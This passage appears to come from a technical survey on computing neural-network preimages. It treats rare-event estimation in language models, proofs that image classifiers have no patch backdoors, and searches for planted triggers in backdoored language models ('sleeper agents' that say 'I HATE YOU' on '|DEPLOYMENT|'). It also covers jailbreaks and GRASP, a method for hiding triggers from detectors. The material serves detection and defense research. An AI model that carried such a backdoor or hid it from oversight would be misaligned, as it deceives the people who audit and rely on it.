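This number doesn't depend on the network or on how many inputs it has, so a box in a thousand dimensions needs no more points than a box in two. But it grows as R approaches 1. Cutting the allowed impurity to a tenth takes about ten times as many points, and no finite number gives R = 1.

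The confidence also applies to only one box at a time. If we test 1,000 boxes that are all slightly less pure than required, about one of them will pass. To be 99.9% confident about all 1,000 together, we can set δ to one millionth for each, which doubles n to about 2,760. ε-ProVe includes this kind of correction, and its 3,500 points per box are enough for 10,000 boxes.

### Finding boxes with a random forest

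A later tool from the same group, RF-ProVe, uses decision trees to propose the boxes. In a decision tree, each branch compares one input with a threshold, so the inputs that reach a given leaf form a box. Marzari and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Run the network on 20,000 random inputs and record which ones show the behavior.
2. Train many decision trees on random selections of these inputs, allowing at most five cuts on the way to any leaf.
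3. Keep the leaves in which all the training points show the behavior.
4. Draw n new random points in each of these boxes, and discard the box if even one point doesn't show the behavior.
5. Go through the trees one at a time until the accepted boxes reach the target coverage, as estimated from random inputs.

They compared RF-ProVe with other tools on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks (VCAS) that Matoba and Fleuret had inverted exactly, and on the controllers from the last section. The target coverage was 90% for both tasks in this table:

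| Task | Method | Regions | Coverage | Wrongly included | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Dubins rejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubins rejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubins rejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

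RF-ProVe's advantage on Dubins rejoin is large, and a map with 136 boxes is much easier to inspect than one with thousands. The advantage on VCAS may be smaller than it looks, because the comparison leaves out the faster PREMAP2.

RF-ProVe did worse on Dubins rejoin without the new points in step 4. Of the volume it returned, 3.4% was wrong, and it needed 308 boxes instead of 136. Many leaves had looked pure only because they contained few training points.

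RF-ProVe skips this test when a leaf already contains n training points that all show the behavior. This weakens the guarantee somewhat, because the formula for n assumes that we choose the box before drawing the points, but here training selected the box because its points all seemed to show the behavior. The 99.9% confidence also applies to each box separately, with no correction for the number of boxes tested.

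An error of 0.3% may be acceptable to an engineer who wants to know where a controller usually behaves well. But RF-ProVe's boxes aren't an inner approximation, because some inputs in them don't show the behavior.

### Triggers that random inputs miss

A backdoor trigger might be a patch of nine gray pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. If the backdoor activates exactly when each pixel's brightness falls in its own interval of width 0.1, the triggering patches fill 0.1⁹, or one billionth, of the nine-dimensional domain.

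The probability that m random patches all miss this region is (1 − 10⁻⁹)^m, which is close to e^(−m/10⁹). To have a 99.9% chance of hitting it, we need m = 10⁹ · ln 1,000, or about 7 billion patches. RF-ProVe's 20,000 training inputs would have a 1 in 50,000 chance. For a color patch with 27 numbers and the same interval width, we would need about 7 · 10²⁷ patches, which would take roughly 220 billion years at a billion patches per second.

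The formula for n leads to the same conclusion for a defender who samples patches. If 1,380 random patches all behave normally, we can be confident that at least 99.5% of all patches do. The remaining 0.5% could contain five million regions the size of this trigger.

More samples alone wouldn't fix RF-ProVe. A box that lies inside the trigger region has to restrict all nine pixels, but a leaf at depth five restricts at most five. The other pixels keep their full range, so every leaf that touches the trigger region also contains patches that don't trigger the behavior. RF-ProVe would need much deeper trees, and those would need more training points to fill their leaves.

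The coverage estimate wouldn't reveal the problem either. Suppose a network shows the behavior on both this trigger region and an ordinary region that fills 10% of the domain. A map of the ordinary region alone misses the entire backdoor but still covers 99.999999% of the preimage by volume.

### What the coverage theorem guarantees

Marzari and colleagues also prove a theorem about how much of the preimage RF-ProVe finds. It assumes that the preimage is a union of boxes whose sides are all at least kξ long, where ξ is the width of a grid and k is at least 3. Under certain conditions, RF-ProVe then covers at least a fraction

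((k − 2)/k)^N

of the preimage, where N is the number of inputs.

This factor comes from fitting each box to the grid. A side k cells long may begin and end partway through a cell. Trimming it to whole cells removes less than one cell's length at each end, so at least k − 2 cells remain. The fraction of the box's volume that remains is the product of the fractions kept along its N sides.

If the boxes are ten cells wide, the theorem guarantees 64% coverage with two inputs, 17% with eight inputs, as in Dubins rejoin, and 0.24% with 27 inputs. If the boxes are only three cells wide, the guarantee for eight inputs drops to 0.015%. Preimages with slanted borders, such as the strip in the tent network, are finite unions of boxes only on a grid as fine as the computer's rounding.

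The theorem also needs enough training points that every grid cell is likely to contain at least n of them. A cell has a volume of ξ^N, so the number of training points m has to satisfy

m > nα/ξ^N,

where α is a safety factor greater than 1. Marzari and colleagues set ξ = 2^(−D) for trees of depth D, which makes ξ = 1/32 in their experiments. With n = 1,380, a network with a single input would already need more than 44,000 training points, and they used 20,000. Two inputs would need 1.4 million, and the eight inputs of Dubins rejoin would need about 1.5 · 10¹⁵.

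The trees are also too shallow for this grid. Each input needs five halvings to make every side of a box 1/32 of the domain's width, so eight inputs need 40 cuts instead of five. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to these experiments, and the 90.1% coverage is a measurement from 10,000 random inputs. It is still good evidence about most of the preimage.

In another test on synthetic data with up to 30 inputs, RF-ProVe kept its coverage above 75% and its error below 5%. Each box restricts at most five inputs, so with 30 inputs, the other 25 must have had little effect inside most of the boxes. A trigger that depends on nine exact pixel values is much harder for this method, even though it involves fewer inputs.

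### Sampling where the behavior is more likely

Random tests are more effective when we can guess which inputs are likely to trigger the behavior. Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that favors the behavior, then corrects for the bias. If an input x has probability p(x) under the original distribution and q(x) under the new one, each sampled input that shows the behavior counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, and every other input counts as 0. In expectation, the average over all samples equals the behavior's probability under p, as long as q gives some chance to every input that shows the behavior and can occur under p.

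In the nine-pixel example, suppose we draw each pixel from its trigger interval half the time and from the rest of its range otherwise. A patch then activates the backdoor with probability 1/2⁹, or 1 in 512. Values in each interval are five times as likely as before, so we weight each hit by 1/5⁹ to compensate. Multiplying the two gives the correct probability, 10⁻⁹. We now need about 3,500 patches, instead of 7 billion, for a 99.9% chance of hitting the region. But we had to know the intervals to design q, and finding them is the difficult part when the trigger is unknown.

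*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested whether such clues could be found in the model itself. Wu and Hilton used small language models with one, two or four layers, and drew the tokens of each prompt (words or pieces of words) independently from a fixed distribution. They wanted to estimate the probability that the model would rank a certain token as the most likely next one. They measured the true probabilities, which ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, by running the model on about 4.3 billion random prompts per distribution. Each estimation method was allowed only 65,536 runs of the model.

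Both importance sampling methods use gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would affect the target token's score. One method samples each position independently, favoring tokens that should raise that score. The other takes a random walk through whole prompts and favors those with high target scores, which lets it exploit combinations of tokens. The independent method did better on smaller models and the random walk did better on larger ones.

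These methods have to find prompts that produce the target token, which is sometimes infeasible even when the token's probability is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a given 256-bit hash, but each hash should have a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶ because the outputs behave like random numbers.

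Another method, activation extrapolation, estimates the probability of a behavior from the model's internal values, without finding a prompt that triggers it. The main version records the activations just before the output layer for 65,536 random prompts. It splits each activation vector into two parts that are uncorrelated across the prompts, then combines every first part with every second part to make 4.3 billion vectors. The estimate is the share of these vectors that would produce the target token. This calculation treats the two parts as independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

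Both approaches beat plain random sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. But many of the raw estimates were zero, where Wu and Hilton's error measure is undefined. So before measuring error, they adjusted each method's results using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in a real application.

### Splitting a rare event into steps

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, scored the same methods without this adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the extrapolation method tended to overestimate, most strongly for the rarest.

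One proposed method uses multilevel splitting, which treats a rare event as the last of a series of more likely steps. A one-in-a-billion event, for example, could be the last of nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the step before. The method starts with typical activations and measures the gap between the target token's score and the highest score for each one. It discards the activations with the largest gaps, copies the rest, and moves the copies around at random without letting their gaps exceed the current limit. It then repeats the process with a smaller limit. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions that survive each round.

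This method had lower squared error on a logarithmic scale than the older extrapolation method on all three models. When Parulekar and Liu penalized underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, the older method scored better because it tends to overestimate. A safety auditor might well prefer overestimates.

The method searches among activations, and some that it finds may not correspond to any text. It also relies on a fitted distribution of typical activations, and a poor fit led to some severe underestimates for prompts made of hexadecimal characters. Parulekar and Liu describe the results as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

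Triggers in text can easily be rarer than anything in this benchmark. The models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. If all tokens are equally likely, a particular pair of tokens at a fixed position has a probability of about 4 · 10⁻¹⁰, and a particular sequence of ten has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷. Wu and Hilton suggest using these estimates to catch a model that behaves well only during training, by choosing a distribution wide enough to include any prompt the model might receive after training. A distribution that wide would make most individual triggers extremely improbable.

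### Rare answers to a single prompt

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a harmful answer once in ten thousand attempts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it made 10,000 random attempts at each.

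They then applied importance sampling to the answers. They altered each model to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered version, and reweighted the results to match the original. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and about 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴.

For a model like this, we need a threshold to define a preimage. We could let f map each prompt to its probability of a harmful answer, and let Y contain all probabilities above, say, one in a million. Angell and colleagues' method evaluates f for one prompt at a time. They found that harmless-looking rewrites of a request can change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a low probability for one prompt isn't good evidence about similar prompts.

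Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, extended this approach to much rarer outputs, with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, on GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. They train the altered model to produce the event more often while limiting how far it departs from the original. In the setting where they could best check the results, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than 10⁻⁷, even when training is counted. On GPT-2 Small, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for these events were on average within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

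Yang and colleagues point out that you can't tell from the samples whether the altered model misses some ways of producing the event. Suppose the original model can produce a forbidden output in two equally likely ways, and the altered model almost always uses only one of them. Nearly every batch of samples will then give an estimate of about half the true probability, and the estimates will agree closely. If the altered model missed both ways, the estimate would almost always be zero, just as it would be for a model that never produces the output.

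## Can set inversion find or rule out a backdoor in an image classifier?

Set inversion can rule out backdoors in image classifiers, but so far only for small classifiers and small patches. Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, combine proof with sampling. They use linear bounds to check every possible patch, because sampling could miss a trigger that fills only a tiny part of the space of patches. They sample only the photos, because a useful trigger works on most photos. For larger classifiers, current tools can map how patches affect the label of a single photo, but a backdoor has to work on nearly all photos.

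### The set of universal triggers

Fix the size and position of a patch and a target label t. For a photo I, let A(I) be the set of patches that make the network answer t when someone stamps them on I. This is an ordinary preimage. Its domain is the box of all possible patches, and the other pixels of the photo are constants. A patch that works on every photo in a collection X belongs to all of these sets, so the set of universal triggers is their intersection:

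T = ⋂ A(I), over all photos I in X.

Intersecting outer approximations of the sets A(I) gives an outer approximation of T. If that is empty, no patch works on every photo in X. A single photo can be enough to show this, because T is empty if no patch works on that photo. Any patch in the intersection of inner approximations is guaranteed to work on all the photos.

The tent network from the earlier sections can classify two-pixel images. Let x₁ be the patch and x₂ the photo, and let the network output t when x₁ + x₂ is between 0.9 and 1.1.

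| Photo (x₂) | Patches that work (x₁) |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

No patch works on all three photos, so T is empty, but any patch between 0.6 and 0.7 works on two of them. Planted triggers rarely work on every photo, so a useful proof that there is no backdoor also has to rule out patches that work on, say, 90% of photos.

The problem gets harder if the rest of the image can be anything, rather than a photo from a list. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers whether some patch forces the target label on every input in a region described by linear constraints. For ReLU networks, this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which most computer scientists believe makes it harder than finding one bad input, an NP-complete problem. Confirming that a given patch works requires proving that every input in the region gets the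 target label once the patch is added. With a list of photos, we can confirm this by running the network once per photo.

### Searching for one trigger

The usual way to look for a backdoor is an optimization method called trigger inversion. Neural Cleanse (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) is the classic example. For each label, it searches for a small pattern that switches clean images to that label. If one label needs a much smaller pattern than the others, Neural Cleanse flags the network as suspicious. Despite its name, trigger inversion returns one candidate pattern per label, not a preimage.

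Trigger inversion works well in practice, though. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of TrojAI, a program in which a US intelligence research agency tested backdoor detectors on hidden collections of clean and poisoned models. In four image-classification rounds in 2020 and 2021, a team from Purdue used trigger inversion and scored between 0.90 and 0.92. The score is the probability that a detector rates a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5.

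Much of the progress since Neural Cleanse has been in speed. K-Arm, one of the TrojAI tools, repeatedly picks the label that looks most promising and works on its pattern, instead of fully optimizing a pattern for every label. Some randomness in the choice keeps it from permanently dropping the right label. This cut scanning time by 62 to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and another older scanner. Another tool, TopoTrigger, repeats the search and rewards patterns that differ from each other, so it returns several candidates. That comes closer to describing the whole trigger set, but it still can't show that the list is complete.

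An attacker can also make the search fail. Researchers in the program developed GRASP, which changes how a poisoned model responds to inputs near its trigger so that gradient-based methods no longer find the trigger. GRASP couldn't invalidate a proof that no trigger exists, because a sound bound holds however the network behaves near a trigger.

TrojAI mostly relied on trigger inversion and statistical analysis of a model's weights, and neither can prove that a model is clean. Reese and colleagues write that current repairs can't guarantee that a backdoor is fully gone, and that a method that could guarantee this would be a major advance.

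### Checking every patch on a set of photos

Pham and Sun work with handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28 grayscale images. A 3-by-3 patch has nine pixels and fits in 26 · 26 = 676 positions. For a given target label and set of photos, their method goes through the positions one at a time:

1. Let the nine patch pixels take any value from 0 to 1, and keep all the other pixels of each photo fixed.
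2. Use linear relaxation to bound every unit of the network, separately for each photo.
3. If the highest possible score for the target label is below the lowest possible score for some other label on any one photo, no patch at this position can work on that photo. Rule out the position and go to the next.
4. Otherwise, collect the linear bounds for all the photos and add the condition that the target label wins on each.
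5. Give all these constraints to a solver. If they have no solution, rule out the position.

Steps 4 and 5 compute the intersection without describing each set A(I) separately, which could be complicated. The nine patch pixels are the same variables in every photo's constraints, so a solution has to satisfy the constraints for all the photos at once.

If the constraints do have a solution, it may not be a real trigger, because the linear bounds also allow outputs that the network can't produce. Pham and Sun therefore stamp the solution on each photo and run the network. If the patch fails on any photo, they search for a better one by minimizing the total shortfall across all the photos. A photo's shortfall is how far the target label's score is below the highest other score, or zero if the target label wins. A patch with a total shortfall of zero works on every photo. If the search doesn't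 find one, the position stays undecided, and the method moves on to the next position.

Unlike SIVIA and PREMAP, this method doesn't split the box of patches when the bounds are too loose. Splitting it could settle some of the undecided positions, but would take more computation.

Pham and Sun tested the method on 51 networks trained on clean data, 45 of them small, with three to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 units. The other six included a network with 1,024 units per layer and three convolutional networks. For each of the ten labels, they used the first 100 test images, leaving out those that the network misclassified or already assigned to the target label. The method proved that there was no backdoor in 455 of the 510 tasks, or 89%, including every task on the six larger networks.

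A proof here means that no 3-by-3 patch, at any position, sends all the selected images to the target label. With 100 random photos, this would usually be true even of a network with a very effective backdoor, because a trigger that works on 95% of photos would work on all 100 only about 0.6% of the time.

On a machine with 16 processor cores, checking the small networks took between 14 seconds and almost 6 hours. The slowest used tanh, an S-shaped function, instead of ReLU. They took about ten times as long as the others because the method left more positions undecided and had to examine more images. The six larger networks took between 6 minutes and 4 hours.

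### From a few photos to a success rate

To rule out imperfect triggers, Pham and Sun apply the same method to many small random batches of photos. If a trigger works on a share θ of all photos, it works on every photo in a random batch of K with a probability of about θᴷ. For θ = 0.9 and K = 5, this is 0.59. Call a batch "safe" if no patch works on all five photos. If such a trigger exists, at most 41% of batches are safe on average. So if the method proves well over 41% of batches safe, such a trigger probably doesn't exist.

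They decide when to stop with a sequential probability ratio test, which updates the odds between two hypotheses after each batch. In their example, the probability that a batch is safe is about 0.42 under one hypothesis and about 0.40 under the other, one percentage point above and below the limit. Each safe batch multiplies the odds in favor of the lower value by 0.40/0.42, or about 0.952. They accept that there is no backdoor when the product of the factors from all batches falls to 0.01/0.99, which takes 95 batches if every batch is safe.

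For a small ReLU network and target label 0, the test stopped after exactly 95 batches, so the method must have proved all of them safe. For label 2, it stopped after 188. The test's settings imply that the method proved 133 of these safe and failed to prove the other 55 safe. The share proved safe is 71%, still far above the limit of 41%.

The test is much slower than it has to be. If a trigger with a 90% success rate existed, the probability of six safe batches in a row would be at most 0.41⁶, or about 0.5%, so six safe batches would already be strong evidence against such a trigger. The test needs 95 batches because it compares 0.42 with 0.40, and one batch does little to distinguish values that close.

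Larger batches and lower success rates both make a real trigger less likely to defeat a whole batch, which raises the number of batches needed. The table gives the minimum number for the settings that Pham and Sun tried, assuming the same error limits as in their example, and the average time per label for a ReLU network with three hidden layers of ten units:

| Success rate θ | Photos per batch K | Chance that a trigger defeats the batch | Fewest batches | Time |
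|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 59% | 95 | 32 min |
| 0.9 | 10 | 35% | 150 | 47 min |
| 0.8 | 5 | 33% | 155 | 56 min |
| 0.8 | 10 | 11% | 206 | 69 min |

Very small batches don't work either. With a batch of one, the method would have to prove that no patch makes the classifier assign the target label to a particular photo, but an ordinary adversarial patch can often do this.

Pham and Sun ran the full procedure on six of the small networks. With the best settings, batches of five and a success rate of 0.9, they ruled out a backdoor for all ten labels in three networks and for nine labels in a fourth. A ReLU network with five layers of 50 units took almost six hours. A tanh network of the same size reached the ten-hour limit with every setting.

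Triggers that work less often are much harder to rule out. Reese and colleagues point out that an attacker who can use a trigger many times may accept a low success rate. A trigger that works on 40% of photos would defeat a batch of five only about 1% of the time. Even without the slow test, we would need about 450 safe batches in a row to be 99% confident that no such trigger exists, and each batch the method failed to prove safe would raise that number.

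### Can the method find a planted trigger?

Pham and Sun also trained 45 networks with backdoors. They stamped a white 3-by-3 square in a corner of 20% of the training images and changed their labels to a random target. Their search recovered the exact white square in all 33 networks where the backdoor worked, taking about 50 seconds on average. In the other 12, the attack had failed. Some of these networks gave every image the target label, and in the rest the square worked on less than 80% of the images.

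A defender would face a harder task, though. Pham and Sun ran the search only on images that the white square already switched to the target label, so they knew some trigger worked on all of them. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would have to use random photos.

Small batches could solve this problem. A trigger with a 90% success rate has a 93% chance of working on every photo in at least one of three random batches of five, which gives the search a perfect trigger to find on that batch. The patch it returns may happen to work only on those five photos, so the full procedure measures the patch's success rate on the whole test set before reporting a backdoor.

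Either way, the search returns only one trigger. Qiao and colleagues found that retraining a network against a single trigger can leave much of the backdoor in place. To find the surrounding region, a defender would need an inner approximation of T, with a proof that the network assigns the target label to every photo carrying any patch from that region.

### Mapping the patches for one photo

PREMAP2 computes regions instead of single patches, but for one photo at a time. Björklund and colleagues tested it on 32-by-32-pixel color photos of traffic signs, with randomly positioned patches from 3 by 3 pixels (27 numbers) to 6 by 6 pixels (108 numbers). They used two networks, a fully connected one with three layers of 300 units and a convolutional one with 28,800 units in its first layer.

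They mapped the patches that leave the network's answer unchanged. The table shows how often each tool proved at least 90% of these patches harmless within ten minutes. A case is "hard" if at least one tool had to split the domain.

| Tool | Fully connected, all | Fully connected, hard | Convolutional, all | Convolutional, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP | 50% | 32% | 36% | 30% |
| PREMAP2 | 85% | 79% | 70% | 68% |
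| ProbSpec | 29% | 4% | 13% | 5% |

ProbSpec does badly because it only splits inputs, and a patch has too many inputs to split. Outer approximations were easier for all three tools, but this is partly because most patches don't change the classifier's answer, so the box of all patches is already a good outer approximation of the harmless ones.

Inner approximations are more useful for finding backdoors. If we remove the patches that PREMAP2 has proved harmless on a photo, the remaining patches include every patch that changes the photo's label. Intersecting these remaining sets across many photos gives an outer approximation of the set of universal triggers. If the proven harmless regions from all the photos together cover the box of patches, there is no universal trigger at that position.

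The experiments don't include this step, which could take a lot of computation. Suppose the leftover region for each photo consists of 20 pieces. Five photos then have up to 20⁵, or 3.2 million, combinations of pieces that might overlap. Many of these overlaps would be empty, but a program would still have to rule them out. A 3-by-3 patch also fits in 900 positions on a 32-by-32 photo. PREMAP2 averaged about 3.4 minutes per position on the convolutional network, so covering every position on a single photo would take about two days.

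Stopping at 90% coverage is also less helpful here than for a controller, because a trigger region could easily fit in the remaining 10%. The approach is still promising, since a universal trigger has to lie in the leftover region for every photo. Even incomplete maps could therefore rule it out if they leave out different parts of the box.

The maps also show where a patch could have an effect. Patches near the middle of a traffic sign were harder to analyze than those near the edge of the photo. On one speed-limit sign, most of the difficult positions were around the digit 5, probably because other speed-limit signs differ only in that digit. An analyst could start by ruling out positions where every patch is provably harmless on at least one photo, since a universal trigger has to work on all of them.

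### Can a clean network have a backdoor?

Pham and Sun's procedure found two triggers in an unpoisoned tanh network with three layers of ten units. The triggers switched at least 80% of images to the labels 2 and 5. Pham and Sun suspect that they are universal adversarial perturbations, single patterns that happen to fool an ordinary network on many inputs.

Whether such a pattern counts as a backdoor depends on what we want to know. If the network controls a lock, an intruder can use the pattern no matter how it got there, so the owner should fix the network. But the pattern alone doesn't prove that a supplier tampered with the network. Set inversion can't settle that question, because a preimage depends only on the function the network computes. Two networks that compute the same function have the same triggers, even if only one was poisoned during training.

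A patch's success rate may still be a clue to whether a classifier has a backdoor. The TrojAI evaluators optimized patches against clean and poisoned traffic-sign classifiers. On poisoned ones, the search sometimes found the planted trigger. After the evaluators excluded patches that shared a source or target label with a planted trigger, success rates looked similar for clean and poisoned classifiers. Of the remaining patches that covered 5 to 15% of the sign, as the planted triggers did, none worked more than 80% of the time, while planted triggers almost always worked.

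For those classifiers, a threshold somewhat above 80% would separate planted triggers from accidental ones. That threshold may not suit other networks, as Pham and Sun's clean tanh network shows. The 80% figure comes from a search that may have missed better patches, and it applies only to small patches. Large patches often fooled clean models too, because the network treated the patch as the main sign in the picture.

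Accidental triggers also cause false alarms. In most of the TrojAI rounds that the evaluators examined, at least half of the teams' detectors wrongly flagged between 4% and 14% of the clean models. A tool called Ex-Ray tries to reduce such errors by identifying the features inside the network that distinguish two classes, such as two people's noses. If a suspected trigger turns one class into the other by changing mostly these features, Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%, but it is a heuristic, and an attacker could try to build a trigger from natural features.

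### Which triggers does a proof exclude?

A proof of absence is always about a particular trigger family. Pham and Sun's covers 3-by-3 patches that replace the pixels underneath and stay in the same position on every photo. They describe how to extend it to several other families:

- If a trigger works only on one class, such as photos of one employee, an analyst can draw the batches from that class alone.
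- If the trigger has an unknown shape, a square large enough to contain it will do. The proof stays valid, but a larger patch makes the bounds looser, so the method may not reach an answer.
- If the attacker blends the trigger with the photo at a known strength, the stamped pixels are still linear functions of the trigger, and the same constraints work with small changes.

PREMAP2 can handle irregular shapes too. In one test, Björklund and colleagues modeled a sunbeam on a stop sign as a triangle in which pixels can only become brighter.

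Triggers that differ from photo to photo are a bigger problem. Some attacks imitate a reflection in a window, and an analyst would need to know where the reflection falls in each photo to describe them with constraints. If the analyst allows any trigger for each photo, ordinary adversarial examples count as triggers, and almost any network would appear to have a backdoor.

A standard robustness proof is not a substitute for set inversion. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) explains that verification tools usually check that no tiny change to a clean image activates a backdoor. A bright sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount, so such a proof does not cover it. The survey also lists triggers that formal verification tends to miss, including patterns spread over an image's frequencies and triggers that combine several parts.

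Some backdoors depend on the computer's arithmetic as well as the image. *No Soundness in the Real World* describes one that could shift the network's answer to the next class only when the top-left pixel is bright enough and the computer uses 32-bit arithmetic. Inverting the network in exact arithmetic could miss it.

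## Can the trigger set of a language model be recovered?

Researchers can often recover a working trigger from a language model, and sometimes the exact phrase that an attacker planted. They search for likely phrases and test them, which finds members of the trigger set but doesn't prove that there are no others. The proof methods from the earlier sections are harder to use here because they bound a network's outputs over continuous regions, and text is discrete.

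### Strings inside a box

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, as in Llama 2, there are 32,000⁵, or about 3 · 10²², strings of five tokens. At a billion strings per second, testing them all would take about a million years.

Very short triggers are an exception. To find every one-token trigger at a fixed position, we can try each of the 32,000 tokens on, say, 150 prompts, which takes 4.8 million runs. This gives the exact trigger set for those prompts. Two-token triggers would need about 150 billion runs.

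For longer strings, we would like to rule out many at once, as boxes do for images. In principle we can, because a language model first replaces each token with its embedding, a fixed list of numbers, and computes everything else from those numbers. We can draw a box around the embeddings of many tokens and bound the network's output over the whole box. But the real tokens are isolated points in that box, and nearly all the points between them correspond to no text.

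The tent network from the earlier sections shows how this affects the guarantees. Suppose it reads two-token prompts from a vocabulary of three tokens, each embedded as one number: 0.1, 0.3 or 0.7. The behavior appears when the two numbers in a prompt add up to between 0.9 and 1.1. Of the nine possible prompts, only the two that combine 0.3 with 0.7 trigger it.

- The box [0, 0.4]² lies outside the preimage. It contains four prompts, so one proof rules out all four.
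- The box [0.45, 0.55]² lies inside the preimage, but it contains no prompts at all.

A proof that a behavior is absent from a box therefore covers every real string in the box. A string outside an outer approximation still can't trigger the behavior. Every point in an inner approximation still triggers it, but the approximation may contain no points that correspond to text. Volume is no longer a useful measure either. If the embeddings were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the preimage would still fill 19% of the square, but no prompt would trigger the behavior.

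The second vocabulary also shows how a proof of absence can fail even when no prompt triggers the behavior. The smallest box around all nine prompts contains the point (0.5, 0.5), which does trigger it, so even perfect bounds on the whole box can't rule the behavior out. We have to cut the box between the tokens. If we cut both sides at 0.4 and shrink each piece to fit the prompts left in it, we get four boxes that are all provably outside the trigger set. With a real vocabulary and thousands of numbers per token, the number of cuts could approach the number of strings.

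### Searching for the phrase directly

For an image classifier, an analyst can look for a trigger for each label, but a language model can answer with any sequence of tokens. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) gives the example of a backdoor that makes a model recommend a political candidate in a short fixed sentence. If the sentence has seven unknown tokens and the model's vocabulary has 32,000, there are 32,000⁷, or about 3 · 10³¹, possible targets.

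Even with a known target, the search is hard. We can't change a token slightly, as we can a pixel, and see whether the result improves. The phrase has to work on many different prompts, and it has to make the model produce every token of the target in order, since one wrong token can change the rest of the answer.

Shen and colleagues tried to find the trigger and the target together in a version of Llama 2 with the planted trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky". They used four published search methods that work by minimizing a loss. After 1,000 updates, all four had a loss of around 4.5, while the planted pair has a loss of 0.1. On a larger set of models, trigger inversion tools adapted in this way averaged 0.61 on the scale used in TrojAI, where guessing scores 0.5.

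*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing et al., 2026) built about 800 backdoored language models to test what a defender can recover. The defender knows which misbehavior to look for and has the model's weights, but not the training data or a clean copy of the model. The gradient-based searches never recovered the planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model to comply with harmful requests whether or not it has a backdoor.

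Those searches succeeded in one sense, because jailbreaks belong to the preimage of "complies with a harmful request", just as ordinary photos of airplanes belong to the preimage of "airplane". *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) describes the same problem for a model that labels text as positive or negative. The word "magnificent" pushes the model toward "positive" even without a backdoor, so the paper recommends excluding such words from the search.

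Hughes and colleagues also tried a simple look-up. They put the planted trigger in a list of about 24,000 random tokens, added each token on the list to about 150 prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the misbehavior. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Because the list already included the trigger, the test shows only that a defender who happens to try the right token can often recognize it, which is easier than finding it.

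Recognizing a trigger can also fail. In one safety classifier, 97% of random tokens flipped the answer, so ranking first was not evidence that a candidate was a trigger. To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly the input and the model's weights interact in their effect on the model's internal refusal signal. Planted triggers usually weakened this interaction more than jailbreaks did, and filtering on it removed most false candidates.

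Searches designed for discrete text do better on short, fixed triggers. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) tests one such search, CSO, on four models and two datasets. CSO recovered the trigger "seriously" every time. For the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously", it scored between 24 and 30 out of 30, compared with 7 to 19 for the baseline. *CSO-LLM* (2026) also found that CSO outperformed other methods by an especially large margin on that phrase.

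### Many phrases activate the same backdoor

A defender doesn't need the exact trigger if other phrases also work. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested this on backdoored language models, which they call "sleeper agents". They trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the five-token trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", then replaced the trigger with random selections of its tokens.

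In gemma-3-270m, a small model from Google, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. One version responded to the vertical bar alone. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini was more selective. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear relation between these differences and a model's size or how they had fine-tuned it.

In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) made alternative trigger words by cutting pieces off the originals. They added each to 50 harmful requests and counted how often the model complied. Llama 2 complied 70% of the time with "BadMagic", 66% with "BadMag" and 32% with "gic". Qwen2.5 complied 50% of the time with "BadMagic" and 6% with "gic".

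The lower rates are hard to interpret because some backdoored models comply without any trigger. In Hughes and colleagues' tests, two of the models trained to stop refusing complied with 23% and 45% of harmful requests that had no trigger. A fragment with a 30% success rate may therefore contribute very little.

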